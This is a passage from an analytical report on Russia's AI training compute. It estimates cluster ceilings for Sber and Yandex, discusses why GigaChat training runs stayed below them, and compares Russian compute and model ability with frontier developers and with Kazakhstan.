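| GigaChat 3 Lightning | Sber | November 2025 | 1.8 | 20 | 2.2 | medium |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Sber | November 2025 | 36 | 14–20 | 30–43 | medium |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | July 2026 | 28 | 14–20 (assumed) | 24–34 | low |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | Yandex | November 2026 | 3 | 17.5 | at least 3.2 | high |

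Sber's two Ultra models each used at least three times as much compute as the third-largest run in the table. The table is incomplete because developers haven't published sizes and token counts for some of their commercial models, such as YandexGPT 5 Pro.

### What 90 days of training could reach

The hardware formula also gives the most compute that a cluster could put into one model in a given time. The next table assumes a 90-day run. The 40% column shows what a well-run cluster might achieve, and the 13% column uses the estimate for YaLM. Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs appear three times, with different mixes of A100s and H100s.

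| Cluster | Ceiling at 40%, 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling at 13%, 10^24 FLOP | GigaChat 3 Ultra as a share of the 40% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis (1,592 A100s) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 196–280% |
| 9,000 A100s | 8.7 | 2.8 | 35–49% |
| 6,000 A100s and 3,000 H100s | 15 | 4.9 | 20–29% |
| 9,000 H100s | 28 | 9.0 | 11–16% |

The calculation for Chervonenkis is 1,592 × 312 trillion × 7.776 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The rows with 9,000 chips are based on the assumption, made without evidence, that all the chips could work as one cluster.

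GigaChat 3 Ultra was clearly too large for any single Russian machine on the TOP500 to train in a practical time. Training it in 90 days at 40% utilisation would have taken 980–1,400 H100s or 3,100–4,500 A100s. Sber's best listed machine, Christofari Neo, has 792 A100s and would have needed 12 to 17 months. Sber is very unlikely to have used Christofari Neo for a single run for that long, because the company also released its GigaChat 2 models earlier in 2025.

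This is evidence that Sber obtained a large number of accelerators after 2021, and unlike the anonymous expert's figure, it doesn't depend on anyone's account of what the bank bought. But it doesn't show whether Sber owns the chips or whether they are in Russia, since the bank could have rented some of them abroad.

Sber's training run also suggests that the low estimate of Russia's usable stock is too pessimistic, unless the run lasted much longer than 90 days or took place abroad. That estimate was 1,000 H100-equivalents in the whole country in late 2026, spread over many owners. Sber alone probably used about that many to train one model in 2025, and more if its utilisation was below 40%.

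At 40% utilisation, Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer alone could have trained YandexGPT 5 Lite in 43 days and done the added training for Alice AI LLM in 23–38 days. Even at 13%, neither run would have taken more than about four and a half months. Yandex's published training runs are therefore not evidence that it has bought many accelerators since 2022, though it may have.

### Why Sber's runs fall below the ceiling

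At 40% utilisation, Sber's 9,000 GPUs could have supported a training run two to nine times as large as GigaChat 3 Ultra's. Several things could explain why Sber didn't attempt one.

The simplest explanation is that Sber had fewer useful chips than the expert said. A stock of 1,500 H100s would have been enough to train both Ultra models, one after the other, so the training record alone can't rule out a total far below 9,000.

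Low utilisation could also explain much of the gap. If Sber's utilisation was no better than the 13% Yandex achieved with YaLM, 9,000 A100s would have needed at least 96 days to train GigaChat 3 Ultra, and there would be no shortfall. Sber has had several years to improve since its first models, so 13% is probably too low for 2025. Utilisation of 20–25% is plausible and would cut the ceilings by about half.

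Other work took some of the chips. The Sber team ran more than 1,500 experiments to refine the training recipe for GigaChat 3.5, according to GigaChat's release note. If each experiment had used a thousandth of the final run's compute, together they would have used more than 1.5 times as much compute as that run.

Sber also had to produce part of its training data. GigaChat 3's corpus includes about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which AI models wrote or reworked. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model as large as GigaChat 3 Ultra would have needed 4 × 10^23 FLOP to write them all. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. At 10% utilisation, generating the tokens would have taken about half as much chip time as the training run at 40%. A smaller model could have done it with much less compute.

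Serving GigaChat's users also takes chips. The 8-bit version of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra takes up about 700 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. The example on its model card spreads the model over 16 GPUs on two machines. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is small enough to run on eight GPUs, and its model card emphasises that it is about 40% more compact. A developer with plenty of spare chips would have had less reason to make its new flagship smaller.

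A shortage of text is a weaker explanation. According to Import AI (2025), Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Llama 4 on 30 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen models on up to 35 trillion. GigaChat 3 Ultra's 14–20 trillion is at the lower end of this range but not unusual. Sber could also have used more compute on the same text by making the model larger. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens would have taken 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the ceiling for 9,000 A100s.

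Good Russian text is much scarcer than text in general. The web data described in *GigaChat Family* contained 4.4 trillion unique tokens, of which only 26% were Russian. Training also made almost six passes over the programming code, on average. The shortage of data may limit how much Sber gains from a larger training run, but doesn't prevent one.

Staffing could also limit the size of a training run. *GigaChat Family* credits five people with preparing the data for the base model and three with training it, though it also thanks many technical teams. A run on several thousand chips needs engineers who can keep it going through frequent hardware failures. A team of this size might have chosen a smaller run that it was confident of finishing.

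Building on foreign models helps explain why Yandex's runs were smaller, but not Sber's shortfall, because Sber trained both Ultra models from scratch. Repeating Alibaba's training of Qwen3-235B-A22B would have taken Chervonenkis about nine months at 40% utilisation. All three of Yandex's listed machines would have needed almost four months, even if they worked together perfectly. By starting from Alibaba's weights, Yandex got a model of that size using about a month of Chervonenkis's time.

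Of these explanations, a combination of competing work and utilisation below 40% seems the most likely for Sber. It doesn't require the expert's figure to be wrong, and there is direct evidence that Sber ran experiments, generated synthetic data and had to serve users. Knowing how many chips trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, and for how long, would show how much utilisation contributed. It would also set a firm minimum for the size of Sber's largest cluster, though it would not show how many chips the bank owns in total.

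## How far behind the frontier Russia is

The largest known training run of 2025 used well over 100 times as much compute as the largest Russian one. Developers elsewhere first trained a model with as much compute as the largest Russian run about three years before it. Russian models lag less in ability and are probably one to two and a half years behind the best American models, although there is much less evidence on ability.

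"How far behind" can refer to any of three gaps:

- The **compute ratio** is the size of the frontier's largest training run, or largest cluster, divided by the size of Russia's.
- The **compute lag** is the time between the frontier's first run of a given size and Russia's.
- The **ability lag** is the time since frontier models first performed as well as the best Russian model does now.

A Russian company can shorten the ability lag in a few weeks by downloading a Chinese model and adapting it, but this doesn't change either compute gap.

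### The largest runs and clusters

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra followed in November and used 3.0–4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Grok 4 took about 116 to 167 times as much compute.

The frontier passed the scale of Sber's run between April 2022 and March 2023, 2.7 to 3.6 years before Sber reached it. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Sber's run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP.

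The figures for 2026 are less certain because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI's page may also be out of date, since it still gives an Amazon site in New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has overtaken it. Two rough calculations suggest what the largest run of 2026 might be:

- The largest data centre in January 2026 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. In 90 days at 40% utilisation it could do 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.
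- If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026.

GigaChat 3 Ultra was probably still the largest Russian run in November 2026, so the table uses it for both years.

| | Russia | Frontier | Ratio | Compute lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, November 2025 | 3.0–4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 116–167 | 2.7–3.6 |
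| Largest run, November 2026 | 3.0–4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4–4.3 × 10^27 FLOP (projected) | 330–1,400 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Largest documented cluster | 502 H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 2,900 | more than 8 |
| Cluster that probably trained GigaChat 3 Ultra | 980–1,400 H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 1,050–1,500 | more than 8 |

The frontier figure for clusters is Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. It may be too high for a single cluster, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them. The last row assumes Sber trained for 90 days at 40% utilisation, on chips in Russia.

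The eight-year lag for clusters is measured from Summit, an American government supercomputer that opened in 2018 with 27,648 V100s, or about 3,500 H100-equivalents. No known Russian cluster is that large. But Summit was mainly a scientific machine, and most AI developers of the time trained on far fewer chips, so the eight-year figure exaggerates how far behind Russian AI is.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, roughly 100 times the central estimate for all of Russia.

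### Turning a ratio into years

If frontier compute grows by a steady factor each year, a ratio can be converted into a lag:

lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

For a hundredfold gap and fivefold growth, that is 2 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 2.9 years. The table gives the result for other values.

| Growth per year | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
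| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the gap between GigaChat 3 Ultra and Grok 4 equals 3.0–3.2 years of growth. Sber's model came out four months after Grok 4, so the lag is 3.3–3.5 years. This is within the range given by the comparisons with PaLM and GPT-4.

The formula works only if the growth rate applies to the same quantity over the same period. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would take 6.7 years to grow from the size of Chervonenkis to the size of Colossus 2. But Summit was seven times as large as Chervonenkis more than eight years ago. The 6.7-year estimate is too short because the record size grew much more slowly before 2024.

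### Whether fivefold growth still holds

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. That rate is fitted to the whole period, so it could miss a recent slowdown.

The rate seems to have held until at least the middle of 2025. Grok 4 used about 200 times as much compute as PaLM had 3¼ years earlier, so compute grew 5.1 times a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to scepticism about ever larger training runs, but argues that the race to scale up wasn't over.

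Hardware has grown more slowly than training runs. The largest data centre doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Developers have partly made up the difference by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs can't keep getting longer, because at some point a developer could get a better result by starting later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the practical limit at about nine months and says growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster or spread runs over more sites.

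Slower growth at the frontier wouldn't shorten Russia's current lag, which depends on how fast the frontier grew between 2022 and 2025. But it would mean that the same compute ratio equals a longer lag in future. If the frontier grows 3.3 times a year, a hundredfold gap is a lag of nearly four years.

### What insiders and critics say

Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, told a conference in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, according to the Russian technology magazine Computerra. He said China was about six months behind the United States, which would put Russia about a year behind the American frontier. Gref blamed a shortage of compute, which he said holds developers back mainly by limiting how many experiments they can run at once. He thought Russian developers were otherwise as good as Chinese ones.

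Having less compute limits how many experiments Russian developers can run. Each test of a new design for Yandex's latest Alice AI model took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer could run about 43 such tests in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, with 130,000 H100-equivalents, could run about 11,000 in the same time if it did nothing else.

Compute is unlikely to be the only cause, though. According to To Vima, Russian officials say at least 100,000 information-technology specialists left in 2022 and haven't returned. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in the industry, estimates that 70–80% of the country's most talented AI workers have left. Gref was also trying to buy Chinese chips, which gave him a reason to emphasise the shortage.

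Gref's estimate is weak evidence that Russia has fallen further behind. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), industry leaders put the country six months behind its global competitors. Gref's figures a year later implied a one-year gap with the United States. The evidence is weak because the industry leaders may have been comparing different models than Gref was.

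Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on designing machine-learning systems, said in an interview quoted by Mironenko, apparently from early 2025, that Russia was "about a generation and a half" behind. He expected high interest rates to make things worse. A generation has no fixed length. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about two and a half to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a generation and a half could mean about four years, or 18 months if a generation is one year.

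Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who left in 2022, told the Wall Street Journal that Russia was "years behind" and could not catch up. The compute lag is consistent with "years behind". He based his forecast that Russia could not catch up largely on the difficulty of buying chips in bulk.

In May 2026, Vladimir Putin said Russia was one of three countries able to develop their own AI models for sensitive uses such as government and defence, according to *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”*, an article by Kohanets for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. This claim is about independence, so it could be true even if Russia were years behind the frontier.

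Sber trained both its Ultra models from scratch, which supports part of what Putin said. The number three is much harder to defend. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as GigaChat 3 Ultra took two years later. The institute rented its chips from Amazon, so Putin could object that the model wasn't fully independent. But Russia also depends on foreign chips, and Kohanets reports that the first officially registered AI assistant for Russian government employees runs on open-source software from American developers.

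Russia is not a third power in compute either. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. The data cover only notable models and may omit some Russian ones, but including every known Russian run would add very little compute.

The economist Aleksei Kiselev, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't consider Russia a contender in AI at all. He cites weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and stagnant research spending, and describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state. His argument would still apply if Sber received 100,000 chips. It also doesn't contradict Putin's claim, because a country can build its own models without being able to compete for customers abroad.

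### What the rankings show

The best Russian model ranked 25th on LM Arena's Russian-language board in December 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to To Vima. LM Arena is a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Russian developers concentrate on Russian, so a low rank on this board is stronger evidence that they are behind than a low rank in English would be.

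Converting a rank into a lag in ability requires knowing the age of the foreign models with similar scores, and the article doesn't name their versions. The rank alone isn't enough, because one foreign company may hold several places with different versions of the same model. The ranking also predates GigaChat 3.5 Ultra by seven months.

Similarly, the Russian benchmark MERA can rank Russian models against each other, but it can measure how far they lag behind the frontier only if someone has also tested foreign models with known release dates on the same tasks.

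The remaining evidence is consistent with the LM Arena results. In June 2025, Import AI judged that the published scores of Sber's openly available models were significantly worse than their rivals', and doubted the scores of the closed ones. A year later Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, admitted that the models Sber was offering to friendly governments would at first be less capable in some areas than those of Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. He was trying to sell these models, so the admission is fairly credible.

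To Vima also cites Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks Russia 28th out of 36 countries. The ranking measures the strength of a country's whole AI sector, so it is weak evidence of how good its best model is.

### Could Kazakhstan overtake Russia?

After the drone strikes on Yandex, T-invariant warned in Meduza that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI "as early as November" 2026. The warning is most likely based on Alem.Cloud, a supercomputer in Astana, and on the next TOP500 list, which is due that month. On the June list, Yandex's Chervonenkis ranked 101st with 21.53 petaflop/s and Alem.Cloud ranked 104th with 20.48. Without Yandex's machines, Alem.Cloud would have ranked above every remaining Russian system.

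That didn't happen, and Chervonenkis stayed three places ahead in November.

Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud and Russia's Chervonenkis have almost equal AI capacity, at 496 and 502 H100-equivalents. Alem.Cloud has 496 H200s, according to *National Supercomputer*, a page by National Information Technologies, the state company that built it. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The "two exaflops" reported in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Launches Central Asia’s Most Powerful Supercomputer* is an 8-bit figure with sparsity, about four times the machine's 16-bit peak without sparsity.

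AI-Farabium, Kazakhstan's other listed machine, brings the country's total to about 900 H100-equivalents. Apart from Yandex's three supercomputers, the Russian machines from the 2021 list had at most 460. If Yandex's were still out of service in early December, T-invariant could be right about publicly known machines, at least until Yandex restarts them. It is almost certainly wrong about the two countries' total capacity, because Russia's estimated stock is about 18 times as large as Kazakhstan's two machines combined.

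Kazakhstan could match Russia's stock of AI chips within a few years. It plans to install Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026). ServerNews' *Firebird AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* (2026) reports that three companies have signed preliminary agreements to build 480 megawatts of data centres there. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, matching Russia's whole stock would take about 23 megawatts, or about 5% of that planned capacity. However, foreign customers may end up using most of the chips.

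### Why ability lags less than compute

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and many of these methods are public. Sber could copy much of DeepSeek's design without repeating the experiments behind it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, while frontier compute grows fivefold. The frontier's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a follower that gets each new method immediately crosses a hundredfold gap in 1.7 years instead of 2.9. Applying this calculation to the ratios for the largest runs gives an ability lag of 1.8–1.9 years in November 2025 and 2.1–2.7 years in November 2026. Gref's implied figure of one year is shorter, so either he was optimistic or Russian developers had help from other sources.

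Open weights are the most obvious help to Russian developers. Yandex built its Alice AI LLM from Qwen3, a Chinese model, and released it only six months after Qwen3 came out. Maxim Bolotskikh, one of the specialists in the bne IntelliNews article, said adapting open models is often cheaper and faster. Developers can also train on text written by a stronger model, which gives their own model some of its abilities without their paying for the stronger model's training.

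Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of comparison model. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Russian model GigaChat 3 Ultra, from Sber, used about the same amount of training compute 11 months later, but that was less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 used.

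Gref's estimate of six months and Podorozhnyy's of "years" may therefore both be reasonable. Gref was comparing the abilities of Russian and Chinese models, and Chinese developers publish many of their models. Podorozhnyy was talking about Russia's capacity to develop AI, which depends more on chips and people.

### Where borrowing stops helping

A developer that relies on other developers' weights has to wait for each release and can't get ahead of them. The strongest American models are closed, and Chinese companies could stop publishing theirs. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Russia has exchanged one foreign dependence for another. This dependence is a serious drawback for the sensitive uses that Putin mentioned.

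Downloading a model's weights also doesn't give a Russian company the chips to run it. Even with a model as good as a Chinese competitor's, the company may be unable to serve as many users or let the model work on a problem for as long. This matters more as AI systems spend hours on a single task.

Published methods also cannot replace the chips that a frontier-scale run needs. If Russia could join all of its estimated 16,400 H100-equivalents into one perfect cluster and train a single model for nine months at 40% utilisation, the run would use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute. Every other AI service in the country would have to shut down during the run. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, from February 2025. A Russian run that started in December 2026 would finish more than two and a half years after Grok 3. With only the 3,800 H100-equivalents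 that are probably usable for training, nine months would yield 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% of Grok 4's total.
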